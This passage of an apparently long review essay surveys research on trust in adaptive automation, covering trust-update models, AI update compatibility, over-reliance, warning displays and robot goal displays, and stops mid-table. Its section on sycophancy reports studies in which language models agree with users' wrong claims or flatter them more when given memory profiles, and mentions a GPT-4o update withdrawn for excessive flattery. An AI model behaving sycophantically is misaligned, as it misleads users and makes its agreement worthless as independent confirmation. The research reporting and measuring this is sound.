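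The ratings fit Gao and colleagues' prediction that faster adaptation would increase trust, but the two robots differed in more than speed. The slower one used Exp3, the same algorithm as the puzzle tutor, and learned about each person from scratch. The faster one used a neural network already trained on many simulated users. Its advantage may have come from this earlier training, much as Meta's wristband benefits from other people's data. The researchers also demonstrated the difference in speed using simulated feedback, not the participants' own answers.

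The robots' replies are a more serious problem. After each answer, the robot's remark depended on the probability it gave to the option it had just tried. Above 80%, it said, "Awesome, I knew you would say so." Below 50%, it said, "I do not believe it but fine." A slow-learning robot stays below 50% for longer, so people in the slow-learning group probably heard the doubtful remark more often.

An invented example shows how long this could last. Exp3 starts by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. It has an exploration setting between 0 and 1, and higher values make it try the less likely options more often. At 0.2, the first "yes" to the right option would raise that option's probability only to about 28%. It would take ten such answers to pass 50%, and each participant did only 12 runs, so the robot could spend most of the experiment telling a cooperative person that it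 didn't believe them.

Participants did notice the difference. When asked whether the robot saw them as trustworthy, they gave the faster learner an average of 3.52 and the slower one 2.10, a larger gap than in their own trust in the robot. Gao and colleagues suggest that the robot's spoken doubts influenced this rating. People may also have trusted the robot less because it voiced doubts about them, in which case a slow learner that didn't voice them might have earned much more trust.

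The task also gave fast adaptation little chance to go wrong. The researchers told participants what to want, including the second key and information about the walls, and asked them to behave consistently so that the algorithms could settle. Real users change their minds, make mistakes and have unusual days. Suppose a thermostat's bedtime setting is 20°C and its owner turns it down to 16°C one night. A fast-adapting thermostat moves the setting three-quarters of the way towards each new choice, and a slow-adapting one moves it one-quarter of the way.

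| What the owner does | Fast version's setting afterwards | Slow version's setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses 16°C on one unusual night | 17°C | 19°C |
| Chooses 16°C on three nights, as a new habit | 16.1°C | 17.7°C |

Owners would probably prefer the fast version after forming a new habit and the slow one after a single unusual night. In the escape room, participants' wishes never changed and their answers contained few mistakes, so faster adaptation could only reach the right behaviour sooner. The simple yes-or-no task also did not test whether fast changes disrupt what users are learning, as they did in the Washington cursor experiment.

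Gao and colleagues found that people trusted one robot more than another, but speed is only one of several possible reasons. A better test would use the same algorithm at two learning rates, with neutral replies, and would include both real changes in what people want and occasional misleading choices. It would also record how often each version was right, because a fast learner makes fewer mistakes during the learning period, and people might trust it for its accuracy without noticing its speed.

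### Why studies of trust need to last longer

How much people trust an adaptive system can depend on when researchers ask. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference in trust between the robots after the first session, but a gap of 1.25 points by the fourth. It is unclear whether the gap would have lasted over more sessions. The slower robot might have behaved just like the faster one once it had learned what its user wanted. Trust in it might then have recovered, or people might have continued to hold the early mistakes against it.

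Janaka, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure*, argue that researchers should study adaptive interfaces over many situations and several sessions. They write about augmented-reality glasses that decide what information to show as the wearer moves around, but the argument applies more widely. Users may change between the first hour and the second week, and an adaptive interface, unlike a fixed one, may change too. People get used to alerts and start to ignore them, or lose patience with interruptions that seemed harmless at first. An interface that works well after ten minutes may be unpleasant by the third day, and users may come to trust an irritating one as they learn how it behaves.

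Short studies also miss rare failures. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in every 200 uses. A session with 40 uses, the same number as in one mission of the adviser experiment, has an 18% chance of including such a mistake. Someone who uses the system 20 times a day for four weeks has a 94% chance of seeing at least one. Most trust ratings in the short study would therefore come from people who had never seen the system seriously fail, so they would reveal little about whether people trust it again after a failure.

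The students in the adviser experiment used all three advisers, so they could judge each one against the others. This makes differences easier to detect, but an owner who has used only one adviser can't make that comparison and might trust it more or less than the students did.

Janaka and colleagues propose at least three sessions for tasks where trust matters. In their example, a wearer uses a notification system on three consecutive days. On the second day, the researchers deliberately make it show a message while the wearer is avoiding an obstacle. They would record trust ratings and how often the wearer overrides the system. In the paper's hypothetical results, the override rate rises from 5% to 21% after this mistake, then falls to 9% by the end of the third day. A rate that stayed high would suggest that trust had not recovered.

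A three-day study would show how users first react to a mistake, but their trust may take weeks to settle, especially if the system adapts slowly or their routine changes only occasionally. Longer studies cost more and lose more participants. They also need a comparison group that uses a good fixed version of the system, since trust in any new device may change as the novelty wears off.

The override rate has the same weakness as the acceptance rate. When it falls from 21% to 9%, users may have learned to step in only when the system is wrong, or they may have stopped checking.

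## Why trust can be out of date when a system keeps changing

An operator's trust depends largely on how the system has behaved so far. As this record grows, it becomes a better guide, provided the system stays the same. If the system keeps changing, part of the record describes earlier versions, so even an operator who learned perfectly from it could misjudge the current one.

### How one success or failure changes trust

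Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, give a formula for how trust changes with experience. It uses two running totals, α for successes and β for failures. Each success adds an amount w_s to α, and each failure adds an amount w_f to β. The predicted trust is

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

The starting totals and the two amounts differ from person to person. Software estimates them from trust ratings the person gives during training and from the ratings of earlier users.

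In one illustration, Guo and Yang set w_s at 20 and w_f at 50. If α and β both start at 100, trust starts at 50%. A first success would raise it to 120 ÷ 220, or 55%, and a first failure would lower it to 100 ÷ 250, or 40%. After 100 tasks with a system that is right 80% of the time, α is 1,700, β is 1,100 and trust is 61%. Another success would then raise trust by only 0.3 percentage points, and another failure would lower it by only 1.1.

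The formula assumes that the system's reliability never changes, and if that were true, trust should settle. If reliability improves to 95% after those 100 tasks, trust should eventually reach 88%. After another 100 tasks, however, it is only 73%, because the old failures still count in full.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of an operator whose old experiences fade. The operator remembers each occasion as a situation, a choice and an outcome, and expects the system to do what it did in similar situations. Recent and frequent experiences shape this expectation most. Such a memory suits a changing system better, but the operator would still need new experiences to replace the old ones.

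Guo and Yang tested their formula on the ratings of 39 people who used simulated drones to look for threats. Its predictions were typically off by about 7 points out of 100, a significantly smaller error than that of earlier models. Participants followed different patterns, and the researchers called some Bayesian decision makers, others oscillators and others disbelievers.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how single successes and failures affect trust. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

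| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own answers were the same, a failure by the aid changed trust about three times as much as a success. Trust also depended on the person's own answers. People who started with the right answer lost more trust if a wrong recommendation led them to change it than if they ignored the recommendation, although the aid had made the same mistake. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's first answer was wrong.

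If a success raises trust by about 1.6 points on average and a failure lowers it by about 4.3, trust holds steady when the aid is right about 73% of the time. This figure is rough because the size of the changes could depend on how much the person already trusts the aid. But it suggests that trust in an aid whose accuracy improves from 50% to 100% should fall at first and then recover.

### An aid that got better or worse over 300 trials

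Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested an aid whose reliability changed over time. In each of 300 trials, participants had to identify the main colour in a picture, with a recommendation from the aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

Trust followed reliability only when reliability fell. The group whose aid got worse began with high trust and gradually lost it. The group whose aid got better also lost trust, and their trust was still falling when the aid had become 100% reliable, according to *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, an account by the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the study.

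Laboratory evidence suggests that people who start with a poor aid learn to ignore it, then stop checking whether it has improved. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so those who had stopped checking could not have known if the aid had improved. In a second experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust did increase. Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that people start using automation only once it is reliable enough. But a personalised system that learns each user from scratch makes most of its mistakes at the beginning, so people start using it when it is least reliable.

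The same laboratory ran two more experiments in which reliability changed by 10 percentage points after every 50 trials. In both, the pictures were 51% one colour and 49% the other. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people answer before and after seeing the recommendation, which let them measure reliance. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told people the right answer after every trial.

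| Experiment | Told the right answer? | Trust as the aid improved from 50% to 100% | Trust as the aid declined from 100% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell | Started high and fell |
| Holland and colleagues | No | No significant change | No significant change |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Low, with no significant change | Higher, with no significant change |

Trust did not rise in any of the three studies as the aid went from useless to perfect. Holland and Neyedli's result is the most surprising, because their participants could see how often the aid was right. Those who had started with the reliable aid still trusted it more throughout, so their first impression seems to have lasted through 300 corrections.

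This conflicts with the picture-memory experiment, in which trust changed after each success and failure. One possible reason is that Holland and Neyedli asked for trust ratings every ten trials, while participants in the picture-memory experiment gave them after every trial, which may have drawn their attention to the aid's latest result. The colour experiments were also long, repetitive and online, so some participants may have paid little attention. The two later studies had 80 people each, which may have been too few to detect small changes in trust.

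Reliance followed changes in the aid's reliability somewhat better than trust did. Holland and colleagues measured reliance as how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. This rate rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials as the aid improved, and fell by about 3 as it declined. The two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant by itself. Both were much smaller than the change in the aid's reliability, which was 10 points per block.

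People's final answers also got better or worse as the aid did in all three experiments. This is weaker evidence that they noticed the change, because someone who always accepted half of the recommendations they disagreed with would also give more right answers as the recommendations improved.

Feedback had a clearer effect in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where people kept following a language model's consistently wrong advice unless they learned that it was wrong. Even then, their reliance fell close to chance only when they were already very confident in their own answers. Constant failure is easier to notice than a decline of 10 points every 50 trials.

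### How long an estimate stays wrong

Even an attentive operator who sees every result needs time to catch up. Suppose an operator keeps an estimate of how often the system is right, and after each result moves it a tenth of the way towards 100% for a success or towards 0% for a failure:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × result

If the system's reliability suddenly changes by 30 percentage points, the expected error after n results is 30 × 0.9ⁿ points.

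| Results since the change | Expected estimate after a rise from 60% to 90% | Expected estimate after a fall from 90% to 60% | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| 5 | 72.3% | 77.7% | 17.7 points |
| 10 | 79.5% | 70.5% | 10.5 points |
| 20 | 86.4% | 63.6% | 3.6 points |

After ten results, the operator still underestimates the improved system by about 10 points, which encourages under-reliance, and overestimates the worsened system by the same amount, which encourages over-reliance.

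If the system switches between 60% and 90% after every ten results, the operator's expected estimate eventually swings between about 68% and 82%. It is 22 points off just after each switch and still 8 points off just before the next. The expected estimate therefore never matches the system's actual performance, though an individual operator's estimate may briefly match it by chance.

An operator who reacted more strongly would catch up sooner. If the operator moved their estimate three-tenths of the way towards each result, the expected error after ten results would fall to less than 1 point. But a single failure would then lower an estimate of 90% to 63%, even if the system had not changed.

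How long trust stays out of date depends on how many results the operator sees between changes, so the same update schedule can suit one user and not another. If the system is updated weekly, someone who files 50 emails a day may learn how the new version performs by lunchtime, while someone who uses it twice a week will still be judging it by earlier versions when the next update arrives.

Real people revise their estimates less smoothly than this. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, people learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate did not change.

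The researchers compared these reports with a formula that treats a person's initial belief as if it came from earlier results. If someone starts with an estimate p₀ worth S results, then after c successes and f failures the estimate should be

(S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

With p₀ at 70% and S at 10, one success should raise the estimate to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, and one failure should lower it to 7 ÷ 11, or 64%. Biswas and colleagues found that, overall, people's reports moved about half as far as the formula implied, but the reports that changed moved about 95% as far. Reports were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person expected.

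People may learn something without changing their report. Someone whose estimate rose from 70% to 73%, for example, might not bother to move the slider. But if operators do revise their beliefs only after surprises, they could take longer to notice a slow decline in the system's performance than a sudden one, because each failure would seem like an ordinary mistake.

### A good average can hide a weak spot

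An operator can know exactly how often a system is right overall and still trust it too much on particular tasks. Suppose a personalised system is right 95% of the time on familiar tasks and 60% of the time on new ones, and nine tasks in ten are familiar. Its overall reliability is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. An operator who expects that rate on every task will underestimate the system's reliability by 3.5 percentage points on familiar tasks and overestimate it by 31.5 on new ones.

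In 100 tasks, the system will make an average of 4.5 mistakes on the 90 familiar ones and 4 on the 10 new ones, so nearly half the mistakes will come from the new tasks. An operator who checks only those ten could catch four mistakes, while one who checks ten tasks at random could expect to catch fewer than one.

Personalisation makes this pattern likely, because the system has the most data on what the user does most. The operator also has few chances to discover that the system does worse on new tasks. Suppose the operator starts with an estimate of 91.5% for every kind of task, then keeps a separate estimate for new ones and moves it a tenth of the way towards each result. After 100 tasks, only ten of them new, the operator's expected estimate for new tasks will be 71%, still 11 points too high.

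The tasks that the system handles least reliably also change over time. As the system learns a new task, the operator needs to check its work on that task less. If the system discards old data, it may become less reliable on tasks the operator has not done for months. The operator therefore has to keep track of what the system has learned as well as how often it is right.

### When a more accurate system makes the team worse

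In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an update changes which cases an AI gets wrong. A workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions about patients whom the old version would have judged correctly.

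The researchers tested this with an online game. An AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not, and the player could either accept its answer or have the right answer computed. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin went wrong, which might be on blue squares.

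Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, Marvin's mistakes still fit the old pattern, such as occurring only on small blue squares, and these players' results improved. For others, Marvin began making mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. Until they learned the new pattern, these players did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

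An invented, extreme example shows how large the loss could be. The player has learned to work out the answer for blue squares, which make up 20 of every 100 objects, and to accept Marvin's answer for the rest.

| Version of Marvin | Mistakes per 100 objects | Earnings if the player keeps the old habit |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 80% accurate | All 20 blue squares | $3.20 |
| New, 85% accurate, no new mistakes | 15 of the 20 blue squares | $3.20 |
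| New, 85% accurate, all mistakes new | 15 objects that are not blue squares | $0.20 |

With either update, the player could earn $3.40 after learning exactly where Marvin now fails, so the harm from a single update is temporary. If a system changes again before the operator has learned the new pattern of failures, the losses could continue indefinitely.

### Measuring compatibility and paying for it

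Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. An update that introduces no new mistakes scores 100%. In the extreme case above, the old Marvin was right about 80 objects and the new one is right about 65 of those, so the score is 65 ÷ 80, or 81%. Even with a score this high, the player can lose almost all their earnings.

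This score does not depend on the user. The researchers also define local compatibility, which considers only the cases where a particular person trusts the system. If the doctor always checks the AI's predictions for young patients, new mistakes on those patients do her little harm. Local compatibility is more relevant to personalised automation, but measuring it requires knowing the person's mental model.

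Ordinary training does not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital from 200 examples, then trained replacements on 5,000. The replacements were all more accurate on average, but their compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. A 25-fold increase in data is unusually large, so smaller updates might disrupt less.

To improve compatibility, the researchers changed the objective that training tries to minimise:

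total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

If λ is 0, training ignores the old version. If it is 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as the same mistake on any other case. As λ rises, the new version keeps more of the old one's correct answers but has less room to improve elsewhere. In the tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it a lot. Developers can therefore often avoid some disruption with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding all of it may mean giving up much of the improvement.

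*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting the penalty to each user. In one set of tests, choosing the best version of the penalty for each user improved the trade-off by 4% to 60% for the users listed. But these "users" were categories in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, so the tests did not show whether real operators would find the updates easier to follow.

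### How people respond to updates

Compatibility would matter less if people could easily tell when an update had made a system worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether they can in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Over five rounds, 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. The software then chose a new version of the agent that better matched their corrections. In the group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board where the person had corrected it, but only 65% improved its average performance across 18 boards.

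Other participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better one 42.0% of the time, slightly below chance. People who saw a board where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse.

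The familiar board was misleading because it showed whether the agent had learned the lesson but not what it had forgotten elsewhere. Participants still rated that comparison higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, so a designer who relied on such ratings might choose the demonstration that hid harmful updates. The better demonstration would be harder to provide in practice, since the researchers could find the most revealing board only because they knew exactly how to score each version.

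Outside the laboratory, people often judge updates by more than accuracy. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compares opinions in 668,000 Reddit posts about AI assistants before and after new models came out. After Anthropic's releases, the share of positive posts rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 4.4. OpenAI's averages changed by less than a point, but they included a backlash against GPT-5 and a recovery with GPT-5.1. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the share of negative posts rose by 16 points. Reddit users do not represent all users, and readers can learn little from an angry post about whether its author trusts the new model's answers or still relies on them.

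Replacing a familiar system can disrupt people's work and take away features they valued. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5, which prompted a backlash. Lai (2026) found in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that some users had carefully fitted their working methods to GPT-4o. One, who used it as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others missed its personality or objected to losing the choice of model, and one did not care whether the new model was smarter.

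OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests. Access to an old version gives operators time to learn the new one, or lets them avoid it, but only while the company offers it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-4o from regular use in ChatGPT 641 days after its release. During that time, the model's behaviour also changed under the same name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update because it made the model too flattering and agreeable.

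## How personalised help leads to over-reliance, and what reduces it

An assistant that is too agreeable, as GPT-4o was for a time, can lead people to accept its mistakes. Personalised help can also cause over-reliance when a long run of good results leads the operator to stop checking, or when the system applies a habit it has learned to a case that differs from earlier ones. These problems need different remedies. A warning can help an operator who has stopped checking, but only if the system can detect that it is likely to be wrong, which it usually can't when it misapplies a habit.

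### When checking seems pointless

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, observed how 41 students changed their use of an automated aid over 100 trials. In each ten-second trial, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target. They also had to decide whether any of four photographs showed a person, who counted as a threat. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. The aid examined the photographs and reported "danger" or "safe", and the students could accept the report or switch screens to check the photographs themselves.

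The aid reported danger 30 times and was right 21 times (70%). It reported safety 70 times and was right 59 times (84%). Nobody told the students these rates, but they got feedback on their performance after every trial.

| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| "Danger" reports followed without looking | 29% | 54% |
| "Safe" reports followed without looking | 44% | 65% |
| Students who followed over 90% of "danger" reports without looking | 4 | 16 |
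| Students who followed under 10% of them without looking | 19 | 15 |
| Students who followed over 90% of "safe" reports without looking | 8 | 20 |
| Students who followed under 10% of them without looking | 9 | 6 |

The number of students who almost always followed the aid rose significantly, while the number at the other extreme did not change significantly. Schuler and Yang describe those at the other extreme as discarding the aid, but some of them may have been checking it by looking at the photographs after almost every report.

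The students had a good reason to stop looking. A correct decision about the photographs earned at most 5 points, so someone who always followed the aid could expect up to 25 × 0.8 × 5 = 100 points in 25 trials. The students averaged 102 in the first 25 trials, when they looked most often, so looking gained them almost nothing. It also took time from the joystick task, where their average score rose from 156 to 202 over the session, though practice probably explains some of that rise.

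Over the whole session, however, someone who always followed the aid would have missed 11 of the 32 threats. Each miss in the game lost the player at most 5 points, but in real surveillance, following the aid this way would be dangerous because a missed threat could lead to deaths.

The aid worked the same way for everyone and did not improve, whereas a personalised system gets better at its user's regular tasks, which makes checking seem even less worthwhile. Suppose it takes 5 seconds to check a suggestion and 60 seconds to repair a mistake that gets through. If the system is right 80% of the time, the operator spends an average of 25 seconds checking for each mistake caught, so checking saves time. If it is right 98% of the time, the average rises to 250 seconds, which is longer than the repair would take. An operator who then stops checking altogether saves time on routine tasks, but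 also accepts the system's work on unusual ones, where it is less reliable.

### Prompting the operator to look again

Operators who have stopped checking may not see the evidence that would persuade them to start again. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes software meant to solve this problem by watching the operator's choices and showing a warning when they suggest too much trust. The software compares the system's chance of doing a task correctly with the operator's. It counts a choice as over-trust if the operator hands over a task they would do better themselves, and as under-trust if they do a task by hand that the system would do better.

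In an online experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road or look at the image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the images so that people would be right more than 75% of the time on average. In bad weather, the software gave no warning when a person chose automatic inspection once, but warned them if they chose it again at either of the next two checkpoints.

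Some participants saw a red warning triangle, some heard a falling tone, some saw a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, some read the message "This choice might not be a good idea," and others got no warning. An indicator showed everyone the drone's current reliability throughout.

People who got no warning did not change their behaviour when the drone became unreliable, even though the indicator showed this. The warnings significantly changed people's choices, but only one of the four groups that got them became significantly better than the unwarned group at telling roads with potholes from clear ones. *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) reports that the method also worked when over-trust and under-trust alternated, and when people were steering a partly autonomous drone.

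These experiments show that a well-timed warning can work where a permanent display does not. They don't show that people's trust became more accurate, because participants may just have obeyed a message saying they had chosen badly. They would then be relying on the warning instead of the drone, and their decisions would depend on the warning being correct.

The software also has to detect when the system is less reliable than the operator. In the experiment, the researchers controlled both the weather and the drone's accuracy. A real drone might detect fog, but nothing would trigger a warning if a robot misclassified a new task as a familiar one.

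Warnings also take up attention. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out that constantly monitoring a system's confidence can increase workload. It describes a more selective method, Pred-RC, which decides when to show the confidence information by predicting how it will affect the person's reliance.

### Assistants that agree too readily

Language models can be sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them when they should not. Personalisation can make this worse by giving the model more information about the user.

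Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with the conversations of 38 US students. For two weeks, the students used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

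Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from those conversations. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with the majority of human raters in 81.5% of a sample.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full conversations (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
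|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Knowing the user explained only part of the effect. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student also made answers more sycophantic, by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the profiles' contents.

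The students also rated short explanations of political topics written by two of the models. Giving a model a student's conversations did not by itself bring its explanations significantly closer to the student's views. When the model could work out those views, its explanations moved closer to them by up to half a point on a four-point scale. A reader could easily mistake such an explanation for a neutral account that happens to support their opinion.

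Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared the effects of using a user's own profile and somebody else's. They wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, designed to get a model to agree with a doubtful claim, and gave them to 14 models. A response failed if it did not challenge a claim that needed correcting.

A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before their message, raised the failure rate by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was just as large when the claim had serious consequences. Another user's profile made little difference. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points, while long personal conversations, even another user's, raised it by about 2 points.

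Every model did worse with the matching profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Together with the result for GPT 5.1, this suggests that a model can use a profile without becoming much more sycophantic. The experiments don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because both teams chose cases where agreement would usually be wrong.

Sycophancy makes an assistant's agreement less informative. Suppose a user's claims are right 70% of the time, and the assistant agrees with 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. When it agrees, the probability that the claim is right rises from 70% to 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.09), or 88%. Now suppose a memory profile leads it to agree with 75% of the wrong claims, an increase as large as Gemini's. Its agreement then raises the probability only to 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.225), or 74%. The user sees the same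 confirmation in both cases, and may take it for an independent judgement when the assistant has mostly repeated the user's own.

Neither research team measured whether users relied more on the sycophantic answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. The researchers ran quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams, each working with two AI systems at a time. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw each system's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

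When the players started with a wrong answer, they rarely missed a correct one from the AI. But when one of the systems confirmed their mistake, they failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases. The systems had not adapted to these players, so personalisation did not cause the confirmations. A sycophantic assistant would confirm mistakes more often.

### Getting an independent answer

The most direct remedy is to limit the profile's influence on answers when a task calls for factual correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, leaving the profile out of such tasks or summarising it differently. The software would first have to recognise these tasks. It might also lose information that the user needs, since a profile can contain a medical condition as well as an opinion.

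A user can also commit to an answer before seeing the advice. In the quiz tournaments, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When their first answer was right, they kept it 98% of the time. This shows that people can use advice well after committing to an answer, but not that committing first helped, because no team saw the advice straight away. Committing first may have made some mistakes harder to correct, since a team that had settled on a wrong answer could take one AI's agreement as confirmation.

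Users of a sycophantic assistant could sensibly write down their own answer and not reveal it until the assistant has answered. Jain and colleagues cite a study by Fanous and colleagues in which models agreed with users more often when the question already included the user's view than when the user objected afterwards. But a memory profile may still reveal the user's view.

Deciding alone takes effort that the assistant was supposed to save. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments with a related remedy, in which the AI did not give a direct answer. This reduced over-reliance, but people often took longer and did not reliably get better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

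Asking the assistant to explain itself may not help either. In another study described by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced their reliance on wrong ones. A sycophantic assistant can easily produce a reason for agreeing, but it may struggle to find a real source for a false claim.

### A familiar action in an unfamiliar case

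When a system applies an old habit to a new case, its behaviour can look normal. Suppose a user wants a robot arm to reach a glass half a metre straight ahead, but the robot has learned to fetch a mug that stands 10 cm to the left of the glass. If the robot has a 0.6 share of the control, the simple model of shared steering described earlier predicts that the arm will set off in almost the right direction and be only 3 cm off course halfway there. For most of the movement, the arm therefore seems to be helping as usual. It then stops 6 cm to the left of the glass, while the user is still pushing the joystick to the right.

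Other systems give the operator even less information for spotting a mistake. An email program that has learned to put a client's messages in one folder will suggest the same folder when the client writes about a new project, and the button will look the same as it did when the suggestion was right. An assistant that has learned to send routine emails without asking may send an unusual one too, and the user may find out only from the reply.

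SARI's check for unfamiliar behaviour can miss a new goal this close to an old one. If the robot displays its intended goal, the user can see that it is heading for the mug and correct it, even if the robot has high confidence in that goal and has not detected the mistake.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested such displays with 25 people, who steered a robot arm with a joystick. They put groceries on shelves in one task and sorted rubbish from a cluttered table into recycling bins in the other. The robot used a camera and the person's steering to work out which object they wanted.

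The simplest visual display drew a box around the object the robot predicted the person wanted. A more detailed one drew a box around every possible object and showed the robot's confidence in each. Two spoken versions gave similar information. Participants also used the robot without any display, and steered it without help.

With each of the four displays, the robot's predicted goal matched the person's real goal significantly more of the time than without a display, and the prediction changed significantly less often. The control software was the same in every assisted version, so the displays must have worked by changing how people steered. The four displays did not differ significantly from one another on these measures.

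Fewer participants preferred the extra detail in the more complicated task, sorting rubbish. When shelving groceries, 52% preferred the detailed visual display and 24% the single box, but when sorting rubbish, 16% preferred the detailed display and 48% the single box. Few people liked hearing the robot's confidence in each object read aloud, and one found it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all!"

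The single box significantly raised trust in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. The other displays did not significantly affect trust in either task, although they all helped people and the robot agree on a goal.

This is good evidence that people can correct a robot's wrong guess sooner when they can see that guess. But the robot guessed from what the person was doing at that moment, not from past use. The participants were also new to the robot and had reason to watch the screen. Someone who has fetched the same mug a hundred times may no longer look at the box. A display of the robot's goal therefore works best for attentive operators, unlike the pothole warnings, which were meant for people who had stopped paying attention.

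Jain and colleagues suggest a similar display for chatbots, showing the stored details that influenced each answer. A user could then notice that the assistant had applied a preference from work to a family matter. The researchers did not test this.

### Lower trust without less reliance

Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that people can become more suspicious of a system without acting differently, so raising suspicion may not reduce over-reliance. They asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit two AI-written texts of about 300 words. One compared four papers about missions to Mars, and the other defended one of the papers against possible criticism. Participants could ask an AI about the papers as they worked.

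For one text, the AI's answers came with ordinary links to passages in the papers. For the other, a tool called PaperTrail split the answers into separate claims, matched each claim with evidence from the papers, and marked unsupported claims and findings that the answers had left out.

| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
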